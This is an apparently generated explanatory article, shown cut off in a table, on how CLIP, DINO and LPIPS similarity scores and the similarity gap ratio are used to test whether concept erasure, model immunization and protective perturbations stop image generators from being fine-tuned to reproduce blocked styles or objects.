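# CLIP and DINO similarity as tests of whether a safeguarded image generator resists fine-tuning

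## Fine-tuning, the safeguards against it, and what a test must show

CLIP and DINO are vision models that convert an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. CLIP and DINO similarity scores automatically measure how much two images resemble each other by comparing their embeddings. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, used both scores to measure how faithfully an image generator reproduced a particular dog, backpack or vase. Researchers who try to prevent such reproduction have since used the same scores to test their protections. They attack a protected generator, compare its output with pictures of what they wanted to withhold, and count a low score as a success for the protection.

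People want this protection because anyone can alter an image generator once its weights, the numbers a network learns in training, are public. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of new images. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case in which a Reddit user copied the style of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave the resulting model away, as well as an online marketplace for models that imitate particular artists. The target concept is the style, object, person or type of content that somebody wants to keep a generator from producing. Adaptation is fine-tuning a released generator on a few images so that it produces the target concept.

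### How a few images change a generator

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as the openly released Stable Diffusion, learns by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture, and the network has to predict the noise from the spoiled picture and the caption. Leaving out a weighting factor, training minimises

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2$$

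where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $x_t$ the picture with the noise of step $t$ added, $c$ the encoded caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction under weights $\theta$. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

Adaptation resumes this training on a handful of images, and the main methods differ in which parameters they train. DreamBooth changes the model's weights. Ruiz and colleagues paired three to five photographs of a subject with a phrase such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string with little prior meaning. About five minutes of training on one data-centre graphics processor tied the string to that particular dog. They also trained the model on its own pictures of ordinary dogs, so that it would not draw that one dog for every prompt containing the word "dog". *An Image is Worth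 One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced Textual Inversion, which freezes the whole generator and searches for a single new embedding in the text encoder, in effect a new word, that makes the generator reconstruct the three to five images supplied. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models, also freezes the original weights but adds a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has far fewer parameters to train than the matrix it corrects. Users can apply it to an image generator alone or together with DreamBooth.

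According to Shan and colleagues, fine-tuning an image generator to imitate an artist's style takes as few as 20 pieces of art and under 20 minutes on a cheap consumer graphics card.

### Three kinds of safeguard

Developers first relied on licence terms and on filters that block unwanted pictures after generation. Zheng and Yeh (2023) point out in *IMMA* that a user who has the weights can ignore the licence and delete the filter. The safeguards relevant here therefore alter something the user cannot simply delete, either the weights or the images an attacker would train on.

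Developers apply concept erasure before release, editing the model's weights so that it no longer produces a named concept on request. Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues (2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* to remove sexually explicit content and copyrighted styles. ESD needs only the concept's name. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) describes methods of this kind as training the model until its noise prediction for the unwanted concept matches its prediction for something neutral, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt.

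Fine-tuning can bring back a concept that has been erased from a model. Zheng and Yeh took models from which ESD had erased one of ten kinds of object and trained them for three passes over a small set of pictures of the missing object. The share of generated images in which a classifier recognised the object rose from 1.3% to 45.5% on average. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced ESD, had presented erasure as permanent even against a user with access to the weights. Such a user has no filter to delete, but can partly reverse the erasure by fine-tuning. A distinction drawn by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) may explain why. Erasure might make the concept's images unlikely under the model, or it might only interfere with the internal guidance that leads from a prompt to those images. In the second case, much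 of the model's information about the concept could still be in the weights, and a little training might restore the route to it.

Model immunization aims at the fine-tuning itself. The developer again acts before release, but now changes the weights so that later training on the target concept works badly. IMMA, the method of Zheng and Yeh, does this with two nested optimisations:

$$\max_{\theta}\; L_A(x'_I,c';\theta,\phi^{*})\quad\text{where}\quad \phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\phi} L_A(x'_A,c';\theta,\phi)$$

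The inner problem simulates the attack by training the adaptable parameters $\phi$ on images $x'_A$ of the target concept $c'$, as DreamBooth or another method $A$ would. The outer problem adjusts the released weights $\theta$ so that the attacker's loss stays high on other images $x'_I$ of the same concept. Running the full attack at every round would take too much computation, so Zheng and Yeh approximate it with a single training step. The developer must know in advance which concept to block and must have images of it. IMMA also assumes a particular adaptation method, although Zheng and Yeh show examples in which immunization against DreamBooth also worked against Textual Inversion, and vice versa. Their later paper, *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (2024), extends the approach to sets of two or three concepts and removes the need to know the attacker's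 method.

Protective perturbation changes the training images rather than the generator, and the artist applies it before posting work online. Glaze, a tool that Shan and colleagues built with professional artists, first makes a copy of the artwork in a clearly different style, such as a Van Gogh oil painting. It then searches for a small change to the original that makes the internal representation an image generator would compute from it close to that of the copy. Glaze limits visible distortion so that a person can barely see the change. A model trained on the altered images should associate the artist's name with the wrong style.

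A developer can immunize a model against a few concepts known beforehand, but can hardly cover every illustrator who has a website. An artist can protect her own work by perturbation without anyone's cooperation, but she has to treat each picture separately and cannot always replace what is already online. Zheng and Yeh consider this burden on artists the main shortcoming of perturbation.

### The claim under test

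Despite these differences, the safeguards face the same test, which is whether the model still fails to produce the target concept after adaptation. For Zheng and Yeh, an erased and then immunized model should ideally, once an attacker has adapted it, assign a probability close to zero to the images that the original model would have produced for the concept. The original model could not produce images of a private object, such as one particular wooden pot, so photographs of the object serve as the standard instead. In practice, researchers generate a sample of images with the attacked model and compare them with reference images of the target concept.

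A claim that a safeguard resists fine-tuning holds only for the adaptation method, training images and length of training that were tested, and a longer attack can change the result. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) immunized a model against the style of Van Gogh and then fine-tuned it on 20 pictures in that style. The model produced only noise until about step 600, then began to produce pictures that closely resembled the training images, whatever the prompt. When prompted for a cat in the style of Van Gogh, it produced something like a Van Gogh with no cat. Abdalla and colleagues count this as successful protection because the model did not regain a general ability to paint new subjects in the style. That is a reasonable reading for a developer worried about unlimited new imitations, but an artist who objects to near-copies of her existing pictures could well disagree.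 No score can settle the matter without a definition of "producing the target concept".

A safeguarded model must also do more than fail to produce the target. A model that returned only noise, before and after any fine-tuning, would pass the test but be useless. Two further requirements therefore need their own tests.

A safeguarded model must stay useful for everything the safeguard is not meant to block. Neighbouring concepts suffer first. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* reports that erasing "nudity" lowers the quality of pictures of "woman" and "person". Zheng and Yeh acknowledge a similar side effect in IMMA, where recognition of the other object classes fell from 70.6% to 49.3%. Lu and colleagues find a tension between keeping such side effects small and resisting adversarial prompts, which are written to bring an erased concept back.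 A protective perturbation leaves the generator untouched, but the artwork must remain fit to show to clients.

A safeguard must also let harmless adaptation work. People download open models largely to fine-tune them, and a safeguard that blocked fine-tuning on a user's own dog as well as on a stranger's style would remove much of the reason for releasing the weights. When Zheng and Yeh dropped the simulated attacker and only maximized the loss on a wooden pot, the model then produced poor images even when they adapted it to a purse.

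Researchers disagree about whether the full version of IMMA meets this requirement. Zheng and Yeh compared images from the immunized and ordinary models after adaptation, and found that the two sets differed less for other objects than for the target. They concluded that immunization does not hurt adaptation to other concepts, but their comparison supports only the weaker claim that it hurts adaptation to other objects less than adaptation to the target. In one of several tests, Abdalla and colleagues immunized models against a tortoise plush toy and then fine-tuned them on a bass guitar. They report that IMMA badly damages such harmless fine-tuning, and that their own method, GIFT, preserves much more of it. They were promoting a competing method, but they measured harmless fine-tuning directly.

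### Why researchers want an automatic score

In principle, people could judge whether the target concept appears in the images. Shan and colleagues argue that for artistic style, success is "highly subjective" and direct feedback from professional artists is the only reliable measure. But there can be too many images for people to judge. The evaluation that Ruiz and colleagues designed has 30 subjects, 25 prompts per subject and four images per prompt, or 3,000 images for each method. To compare how well just two methods preserved the subject's identity, they collected 1,800 answers from 72 participants.

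Testing a safeguard requires many measurements, because the tester must attack both protected and unprotected models and follow each attack over time. For objects alone, Abdalla and colleagues compared three models on 26 target concepts, or 78 attacks, and tracked the scores throughout training. In their Van Gogh test, the model protected only by ESD regained the style by step 100, deteriorated as it overfitted, and improved again for a while near step 1,300. Someone who inspected only one saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) might have seen poor results caused by overfitting and attributed them to the safeguard.

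Existing detectors can check generated images for some target concepts. Zheng and Yeh used NudeNet, a program that detects nudity, for sexual content. For common objects such as parachutes and churches, they used a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. No ready-made detector exists for one family's wooden pot or a little-known illustrator's style, and there are few reference images to train one on. Style is also difficult because, as Shan and colleagues observe, there is no clear way to define it mathematically. For example, colour may matter most in impressionism and shape in cubism.

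Shan and colleagues supplemented their artists' ratings by having CLIP assign a genre to each imitation and counting how often the artist's true genre was missing from the top three predictions. They concede that this method detects only changes large enough to move an image from one genre to another. A similarity score should detect smaller changes and apply to a wider range of concepts. It requires only a few reference images, with no definition of the concept or trained detector, and a computer can apply it to every image at every checkpoint. Its weakness is that resemblance between embeddings is not the same as the presence of the target concept.

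### False protection and false breach

The score can therefore be wrong in either direction. False protection occurs when the score indicates that the safeguard held but people still recognise the target concept. Suppose a developer immunizes a generator against the style of an illustrator known for thick ink outlines and long faces, and an attacker fine-tunes the model on her drawings. The resulting images have her outlines and faces, and her readers would recognise her style immediately, but the safeguard has left the colours washed out and the backgrounds speckled. If those defects move the embeddings away from those of the reference images, the score falls well below that of an unprotected model, and the developer wrongly reports that the style is protected.

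A false breach occurs when the score indicates that the safeguard failed, although people would not accept the images as the target concept. Suppose a toymaker wants to keep an image generator from reproducing one product, a plush fox with a crooked ear and a stitched badge. After an attack, the protected model produces orange plush foxes on a sofa, but all have straight ears and no badge, and the toymaker would not mistake any of them for its fox. A vision model that registers mainly "orange plush fox on a sofa" may still score them nearly as close to the reference photographs as images of the real toy, and the test would then record the safeguard as broken.

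False protection misleads developers who release the weights because of the score, and illustrators who keep posting their drawings because they think the drawings are safe. The release is hard to undo because people who have downloaded the weights keep them. A false breach misleads researchers, who may abandon a method that works or credit an attack that achieved little. It can also lead a developer to strengthen a safeguard that was already sufficient, making the model less useful and harder to adapt for harmless purposes.

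Both definitions depend on what people recognise, which varies from person to person. In the survey by Shan and colleagues, several artists said they could tell imitations from originals on close inspection, but doubted that the general public would notice. An image that a customer accepts but an expert rejects is a breach only by the customer's standard, so researchers who compare scores with human judgement have to state whose judgement they used.

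## How CLIP and DINO similarity is computed

CLIP-I and the DINO score each compare two sets of images and produce one number. One set contains the reference images, such as a few photographs of the toymaker's plush fox, and the other contains images from the attacked generator. The two scores differ only in the encoder, the network that turns an image into an embedding. CLIP-T instead compares the generated images with a text.

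### From image to score

The program first shrinks each image and crops it around the centre to the encoder's input size, usually 224 by 224 pixels. It then rescales the colour values to match the encoder's training data.

The encoder then computes the embedding. Most encoders in this literature are vision transformers, which cut the square into patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers called a token. They also add one token that doesn't correspond to any patch. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced DINO, explains that this token gathers information from the whole sequence as it passes through the layers. Its final value serves as the embedding. For the DINO score, Ruiz and colleagues chose ViT-S/16, a small transformer that divides the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and produces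 an embedding of 384 numbers.

Next, the program divides each embedding by its length, so that only its direction matters. It then computes the cosine similarity of two images by multiplying their embeddings number by number and adding the products. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Finally, the program averages over all pairs of one reference image and one generated image. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Diffu-LoRA*, a method for adapting generators to new subjects, write out the scores in full. With $n$ reference images $r_i$, $m$ generated images $g_j$ and the prompts $p_j$ that produced them, they are

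$$\text{CLIP-I}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bar v(r_i)^{\top}\bar v(g_j)$$

$$\text{DINO}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bar d(r_i)^{\top}\bar d(g_j)$$

$$\text{CLIP-T}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bar v(g_j)^{\top}\bar u(p_j)$$

Here $\bar v$ and $\bar u$ are the normalised embeddings from CLIP's image and text encoders, and $\bar d$ is the normalised embedding from DINO. In a test with several subjects, researchers compute the scores for each subject and then average them.

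An example with invented embeddings of three numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the two reference photographs have the embeddings $r_1=(2,1,2)$ and $r_2=(1,2,2)$, the two generated images $g_1=(4,2,4)$ and $g_2=(2,-1,2)$, and the prompt, which is the same for both, $p=(1,-2,2)$. The vector $g_1$ has length 6 and the others have length 3. After normalisation $g_1$ becomes $(2,1,2)/3$, which is exactly the direction of $r_1$. The cosine of $g_2$ and $r_1$ is $(4-1+4)/9=0.778$, and the rest follow in the same way:

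| | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Mean over references | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.444 |
| $g_2$ | 0.778 | 0.444 | 0.611 | 0.889 |

CLIP-I is the mean of the four image comparisons, 0.778, and CLIP-T is the mean of the last column, 0.667. Real CLIP-T values are much lower, around 0.3 even for good images. One generated image is as close to a reference photograph as the encoder can measure, and the other is rather far from both references, so a developer who saw only the CLIP-I average would not learn that one of the two attempts had succeeded.

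The two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.889 with each other. The image $g_1$ scores higher, at 0.944, because it matches one of them exactly. A generator that copies its training pictures can therefore score higher than new, real photographs of the same object.

The average over all pairs also equals the dot product of the mean normalised reference embedding and the mean normalised generated embedding. In the example, these means are $(0.5, 0.5, 0.667)$ and $(0.667, 0, 0.667)$, and their dot product is again 0.778. The length of the mean reference vector is the highest score that any set of generated images can reach, and it shrinks as the reference images differ more from one another. Five photographs of the fox from different angles in different rooms therefore give a lower maximum score than five nearly identical ones.

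### What CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose embeddings have the same length, so that a program can take the cosine of an image and a text. Each training step uses a batch of $N=32{,}768$ pairs. The program computes the cosine $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every text $j$ and adjusts both encoders to lower the loss

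$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the correct text for image $i$ among all texts in the batch, and the second is the probability of the correct image for text $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in cosine affect these probabilities, and training adjusts it together with the weights.

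CLIP-I measures the similarity between two images, but no term in CLIP's training loss compares images with each other. Training affects this similarity only indirectly, by drawing images towards their texts. Encoding a visible detail lowers the loss to the extent that it helps match the image to the right text. If two photographs show different yellow clocks and both have the caption "a yellow clock on a wall", training does not reward the encoder for placing them apart, though it does not force the encoder to discard the difference either.

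CLIP probably distinguishes famous things better than obscure ones, because the internet texts it was trained on often contain names. Radford and colleagues built their collection from 500,000 search queries, including the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles. Many training texts must have named a painter like Van Gogh, so features of his style helped to match image and text, but hardly any can have named a little-known illustrator or a particular family's wooden pot. CLIP-I may therefore be weakest for the private objects and lesser-known artists that have no ready-made detector.

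Radford and colleagues changed the training images only by cropping a random square from each. Training therefore pushed the encoder somewhat towards giving similar embeddings to different crops of an image, but not towards ignoring a colour shift when the text mentioned the colour.

### What DINO learns from crops

Caron and colleagues trained DINO on ImageNet photographs without text or category labels. One network, the student, learned to reproduce the output of another, the teacher, when the two received different views of the same photograph. The name DINO comes from "self-distillation with no labels".

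For each photograph the program cuts two large crops and several small ones. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), a study of which parts of this procedure matter, gives the default sizes: large crops cover between 32% and 100% of the picture, and eight small crops cover between 5% and 32%. The program also alters the crops at random by shifting colours, blurring, or inverting bright areas (solarization). The teacher receives only the large crops, while the student receives all of them. Each network converts its crop into a probability distribution over a fixed number of outputs, and training minimises

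$$\sum_{x\in\{x_1,x_2\}}\;\sum_{\substack{x'\in V\\ x'\neq x}}H\big(P_t(x),P_s(x')\big),\qquad H(a,b)=-\sum_k a_k\log b_k$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the large crops, $V$ is the set of all crops, and $P_t$ and $P_s$ are the outputs of teacher and student. The cross-entropy $H$ is low when the student's distribution agrees with the teacher's. If a large crop shows the whole dog and a small one only an ear, the student has to produce from the ear what the teacher produced from the dog.

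The teacher's weights $\theta_t$ are a running average of the student's weights $\theta_s$ and are not trained separately. After each step they move slightly towards the student's by the rule $\theta_t\leftarrow\lambda\theta_t+(1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ between 0.996 and 1. The student and teacher could satisfy the loss trivially by producing the same output for every picture. Caron and colleagues prevent this collapse by subtracting a running mean from the teacher's output, which keeps any one dimension from dominating, and by sharpening the distribution, which keeps it from becoming uniform.

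This objective favours features that the parts of a picture share with the whole, such as the texture of a coat. It also favours features of the setting, since a small crop may contain only background, such as a lawn. It discourages features that change with framing, colour shifts or blur. Training therefore pushes the encoder somewhat towards representing a red mug and a slightly pinker one in the same way, which helps with recognising objects but is a drawback when an exact colour is part of the target concept.

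### Why the DreamBooth paper preferred DINO

Gal and colleagues measured resemblance with CLIP. Ruiz and colleagues later proposed the DINO score as a better measure of whether a generator had preserved a particular subject. They argued that CLIP is not trained to distinguish subjects with very similar descriptions, such as "two different yellow clocks", while DINO is not trained to ignore differences between members of a class and its objective encourages it to represent what is unique to an image.

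The DreamBooth paper compares a reference photograph with another photograph of the same subject, an image from DreamBooth and one from Textual Inversion. Both the CLIP-I and DINO scores were correctly highest for the second photograph. DreamBooth's image looked more like the subject than Textual Inversion's did, and its DINO score was higher, but its CLIP-I score was lower. In the paper's user study, DINO scores also matched people's judgments somewhat better than CLIP-I scores did, though neither matched them closely.

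The argument about training objectives is plausible but loose. Ruiz and colleagues describe DINO as trained to distinguish different images from each other, but Caron and colleagues place it among methods that don't train for this. The loss only pulls together the outputs for views of the same photograph. Different photographs get different outputs because other adjustments in training prevent collapse, in which every image would get the same output. DINO embeddings also group by category to a considerable degree. Caron and colleagues assigned each ImageNet test photograph to a category by a vote among the labelled photographs with the closest embeddings, and with the small transformer this gave the correct category for 74.5% of them. Much of the similarity between two photographs of dogs can therefore come from both showing dogs, even though DINO was trained without labels.

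Later papers have tended to repeat the rationale without testing it. *DreamBlend* (2024) and *DreamMatcher* (2024), which both present ways to improve personalised image generation, justify the DINO score with the same reasoning and cite DreamBooth for it.

### Real photographs as a ceiling

A score of 0.67 is hard to interpret without a point of comparison. Ruiz and colleagues provided one by scoring real photographs of each subject in the same way as generated images. The real photographs averaged 0.774 for DINO and 0.885 for CLIP-I. These averages are below 1 because the photographs differ in pose, light and background, which all affect the embedding.

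| Images | DINO | CLIP-I | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.774 | 0.885 | – |
| DreamBooth with Imagen | 0.696 | 0.812 | 0.306 |
| DreamBooth with Stable Diffusion | 0.668 | 0.803 | 0.305 |
| Textual Inversion with Stable Diffusion | 0.569 | 0.780 | 0.255 |

On Stable Diffusion, DreamBooth scores 0.099 higher than Textual Inversion in DINO similarity but only 0.023 higher in CLIP image similarity (CLIP-I). A safeguard that weakened an attack from DreamBooth's level to Textual Inversion's would therefore barely lower the CLIP-I score.

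The two scores also fall in different ranges. In another experiment, Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned Imagen on five subjects, sometimes leaving out the word for the kind of object, such as "backpack". Without the word, the generator had difficulty learning the subject and could produce wrong images. The DINO score dropped from 0.744 to 0.303, and CLIP-I from 0.853 to 0.607. So a generator can come close to failing and still have a CLIP-I of 0.6 and a DINO score of 0.3.

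The average similarity among real photographs is a practical ceiling, but an image that copies a reference photograph can exceed it, as in the worked example. If four reference photographs have an average cosine of 0.77 with one another, an exact copy of one of them scores $(1+3\times0.77)/4$, or about 0.83.

### Why researchers add CLIP-T

Li and Zhu hold that neither CLIP-I nor DINO scores should be interpreted without CLIP-T, because a generator can score well on either resemblance or prompt-following while failing at the task. A generator that merely reproduces its reference images may get high CLIP-I and DINO scores but respond poorly to new prompts. One that never learned the subject may still follow prompts well and get a high CLIP-T score, with low resemblance scores. Li, Li and Hoi (2023) encountered copying in preliminary experiments for *BLIP-Diffusion*, another method for subject-driven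 generation. They found that training with the same image as input and target could lead a model to return the input image and ignore the prompt.

*DreamMatcher* tested a variant that carried over internal features of the subject without properly aligning them with the new scene. The variant raised the DreamBooth baseline's DINO score from 0.638 to 0.728 and its CLIP-I from 0.808 to 0.854, the highest resemblance scores in the comparison, but lowered its CLIP-T from 0.237 to 0.201. The images showed a static subject that no longer fitted the layout the prompt called for. The near-copies of Van Gogh that Abdalla and colleagues obtained present the same problem in a test of a safeguard. High resemblance with low CLIP-T suggests that an attack recovered particular pictures but not the ability to generate new ones.

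CLIP-T does not catch every such case. Ruiz and colleagues compared DreamBooth with and without its additional training on ordinary members of the class. Without it, the generator reproduced more of the reference photographs' surroundings and showed the subject in fewer poses. The DINO score rose from 0.684 to 0.712, while CLIP-T barely changed, from 0.308 to 0.306. *DreamMatcher* also warns that CLIP-T is an imperfect measure of how well an image matches its text, and notes that some researchers have replaced it with tests that ask a vision model questions about the image. The warning helped to excuse a slight drop in the method's own CLIP-T, but the limitation is real, because CLIP-T uses the same image embedding as CLIP-I and misses whatever that embedding leaves out.

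### LPIPS

Many papers add a third measure of image similarity, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced it because older formulas that compare pixels or simple image statistics often don't match human judgments of similarity. For example, blurring can make a picture look very different while changing its pixel values only slightly.

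LPIPS does not reduce each image to a single embedding. It runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs, and compares the activations at every position in several layers:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(\hat F^{\,l}_{hw}(x)-\hat F^{\,l}_{hw}(y)\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

In layer $l$, which has height $H_l$ and width $W_l$, $\hat F^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the normalised list of activations at position $(h,w)$. The weights $w_l$ determine how much each channel, or type of feature, counts, and $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. LPIPS averages the squared differences over the positions in each layer and adds the averages together. The result is a distance, so 0 means no measured difference. Papers on safeguards often report one minus LPIPS so that higher means more alike, as with the other scores, but this value is not a cosine.

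Zhang and colleagues used human judgements to set the weights. They showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph with two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, compression and flaws typical of image-processing networks. They collected 484,000 judgements in all. They used small patches to keep people from judging by what the picture showed. They point out that whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle depends on the kind of similarity one has in mind.

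LPIPS is therefore suited to measuring how much a picture has changed from its original, such as how visibly a protective perturbation has altered an artist's drawing. It is less suited to deciding whether two photographs show the same fox. If the fox sits on the left in one picture and on the right in the other, LPIPS compares fox with sofa at most positions and gives a large distance, while a single embedding of the whole picture may change little. Ruiz and colleagues used LPIPS to measure variety among images generated from the same prompt, and treated a larger distance as better.

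The LPIPS value also depends on the network, so a value reported without the network's name is incomplete. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a method for detecting generated images, mainly uses VGG16 and takes activations from five of its layers, but AlexNet and SqueezeNet are also available. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) notes that LPIPS has several configurations and specifies the one it uses.

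### Why scores from different papers may not match

"CLIP" and "DINO" each refer to a family of image encoders. Radford and colleagues trained eight CLIP image encoders, including the vision transformers ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. The number after the slash is the patch width in pixels, so ViT-B/32 divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 patches, and the larger ViT-L/14 divides it into 256. Caron and colleagues list DINO transformers with embeddings of 384 or 768 numbers and patches 16 or 8 pixels wide. Ruiz and colleagues specify the DINO encoder in their definitions but not the size of the CLIP encoder.

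A cosine of 0.7 can indicate different degrees of similarity in different encoders, because neither CLIP's nor DINO's training procedure fixes the scale of the cosines. CLIP's loss divides every cosine by a learned temperature, so two encoders can match images and texts equally well with cosines of different sizes. DINO's loss applies to the output of extra layers that researchers remove before they compute the score. Changing the encoder can therefore raise or lower all the scores even if the images stay the same.

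Cropping also affects the similarity score. Taking the central square of an image 768 pixels wide and 512 high removes a third of the width. Even when the image is square, a common DINO recipe shrinks it to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, which discards almost a quarter of the area. If the plush fox's stitched badge is near the edge, either crop may remove it. Cropping tightly around the fox would keep the badge, remove most of the sofa, and give a different score.

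Comparing published results shows how much such choices might affect the scores. In *Noise Consistency Regularization for Improved Subject-Driven Image Synthesis*, Ni, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested on the same 30 subjects as Ruiz and colleagues, and also scored the real photographs and DreamBooth. *DreamBlend* and *DreamMatcher* include DreamBooth as a baseline too.

| Images | Reported by | DINO | CLIP-I | CLIP-T |
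|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | Ruiz and colleagues | 0.774 | 0.885 | – |
| Real photographs | Ni and colleagues | 0.703 | 0.864 | – |
| DreamBooth | Ruiz and colleagues | 0.668 | 0.803 | 0.305 |
| DreamBooth | *DreamBlend* | 0.659 | 0.805 | 0.296 |
| DreamBooth | *DreamMatcher* | 0.638 | 0.808 | 0.237 |
| DreamBooth | Ni and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.778 | 0.329 |

The results for DreamBooth differ for several reasons. Ni and colleagues trained small low-rank corrections instead of the full model and used 10 prompts per subject rather than 25. *DreamMatcher* used 31 prompts and a different set of 16 concepts, drawn from several earlier papers including *DreamBooth*. It also left the invented word for the subject out of the text when computing CLIP-T. The choice of subjects alone can change an average considerably. With the same method, Li and Zhu obtained a DINO score of 0.643 for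 one dog and 0.226 for another.

The rows for real photographs are more informative because no generator was involved, so any difference must come from the measurement or the selection of photographs. The DINO averages differ by 0.071, nearly three quarters of the gap that Ruiz and colleagues found between DreamBooth and Textual Inversion. The cause is unknown. Ni and colleagues do not specify the size of either encoder, and the two groups may also have differed in whether they counted comparisons of a photograph with itself. With five photographs per subject, counting these perfect matches would raise averages of 0.703 and 0.864 to about 0.76 and 0.89, close to the figures of Ruiz and colleagues. This explanation is a guess, but an unreported line of code could produce a gap of this size.

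A researcher who compares a newly protected model's DINO score of, say, 0.60 with the 0.67 that an earlier paper reported for an unprotected model may be measuring only the difference between two scoring programs. It is safer to score the protected model, the unprotected model and the real photographs with the same encoder and code, and to publish the encoder's full name and the cropping procedure.

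### Encoders in recent papers

Papers on subject-driven generation have been slow to adopt newer encoders. *Proxy-Tuning* (2025) computes the DINO score with ViT-S/16, as Ruiz and colleagues did three years earlier. Ni and colleagues cite the original 2021 DINO. Li and Zhu (2026) give the full formulas but do not specify the version of either encoder. Keeping the old encoder makes scores comparable with earlier ones, but only if the rest of the procedure also stays the same.

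The first successor, DINOv2, changes both the data and the objective. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained a model with a billion parameters on a curated collection of images, then distilled it into smaller models by training them to imitate it. The collection contains 142 million images, according to Scardecchia's (2025) survey of these methods, *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*. *Two Global Crops Suffice* explains that DINOv2 keeps the matching of crops and adds a second task, in which the student has to reproduce the teacher's features for patches hidden from the student.

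*DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) presents a further version with more data and larger models. *UltraBench 2* (2026), which compares vision models on ultrasound images, describes a DINOv3 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts and distilled into a family of smaller networks. It tests four of these, with between 86 million and 307 million parameters, so "DINOv3 similarity", like "CLIP similarity", would not specify which model was used.

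Both successors outperform earlier encoders on a wide range of vision tasks, but those results do not show that their cosine similarities are better for distinguishing one plush fox from another. One of DINOv3's main improvements is Gram anchoring, a training technique that preserves the quality of patch features during long training. The usual DINO score is computed from the whole-image embedding, not from those patch features.

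## Turning similarity into a measure of protection

Researchers who test model immunization attack a protected and an unprotected model in the same way, then compare how similar each model's images are to the reference images. They need both scores to judge the safeguard. If the protected model has a CLIP-I of 0.80, the safeguard had little effect if the unprotected model scored 0.81, and a larger effect if it scored 0.95. Zheng and Yeh introduced a ratio for this comparison along with IMMA, and later immunization papers have adopted it.

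### The similarity gap ratio

The similarity gap ratio (SGR) is the fraction by which a safeguard lowers the similarity that an attacker reaches:

$$\text{SGR}=\frac{\mathcal M(x_r,x_A)-\mathcal M(x_r,x_I)}{\mathcal M(x_r,x_A)}$$

Here $x_r$ are the reference images, $x_A$ the images from the unprotected model after adaptation, and $x_I$ the images from the immunized model after the same adaptation. $\mathcal M$ measures image similarity. Zheng and Yeh use CLIP-I, the DINO score and one minus LPIPS, and report a separate SGR for each as a percentage.

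If the unprotected model reaches a similarity of 0.60 and the protected one 0.45, the SGR is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. An SGR of zero means the safeguard made no measurable difference. A negative SGR means the attacker came closer to the target concept with the protected model than with the unprotected one.

The result also depends on the choice of unprotected model. In their tests on artistic style, Zheng and Yeh compared a model from which ESD had already erased the artist's style with an immunized version of the same model. Their SGR therefore measures what immunization adds to erasure. To measure the combined effect of both, a developer would have to compare the immunized model with the original model, before erasure.

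### IMMA's results for eight artists

Zheng and Yeh tested IMMA on eight artists, some famous and some contemporary. For each artist, they generated 20 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 before the erasure and used them to immunize the erased model. They then generated 20 different images for the attack, trained a low-rank correction on them for 20 passes, and prompted the attacked model with "An artwork by" followed by the artist's name.

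The training images in this test are the generator's own imitations, so the test shows whether an attacker can restore what Stable Diffusion had learned about a style. Those imitations are probably close to the originals for Van Gogh but may be poor for a less famous illustrator. If a safeguard keeps an attacker from recovering a poor imitation, that doesn't necessarily show it would resist someone who trains on the illustrator's real work.

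| SGR (%) | CLIP-I | DINO | 1 − LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 4.77 | 18.40 | 17.61 |
| Pablo Picasso | 4.56 | 21.81 | 28.08 |
| Tyler Edlin | 5.87 | 26.05 | 28.67 |
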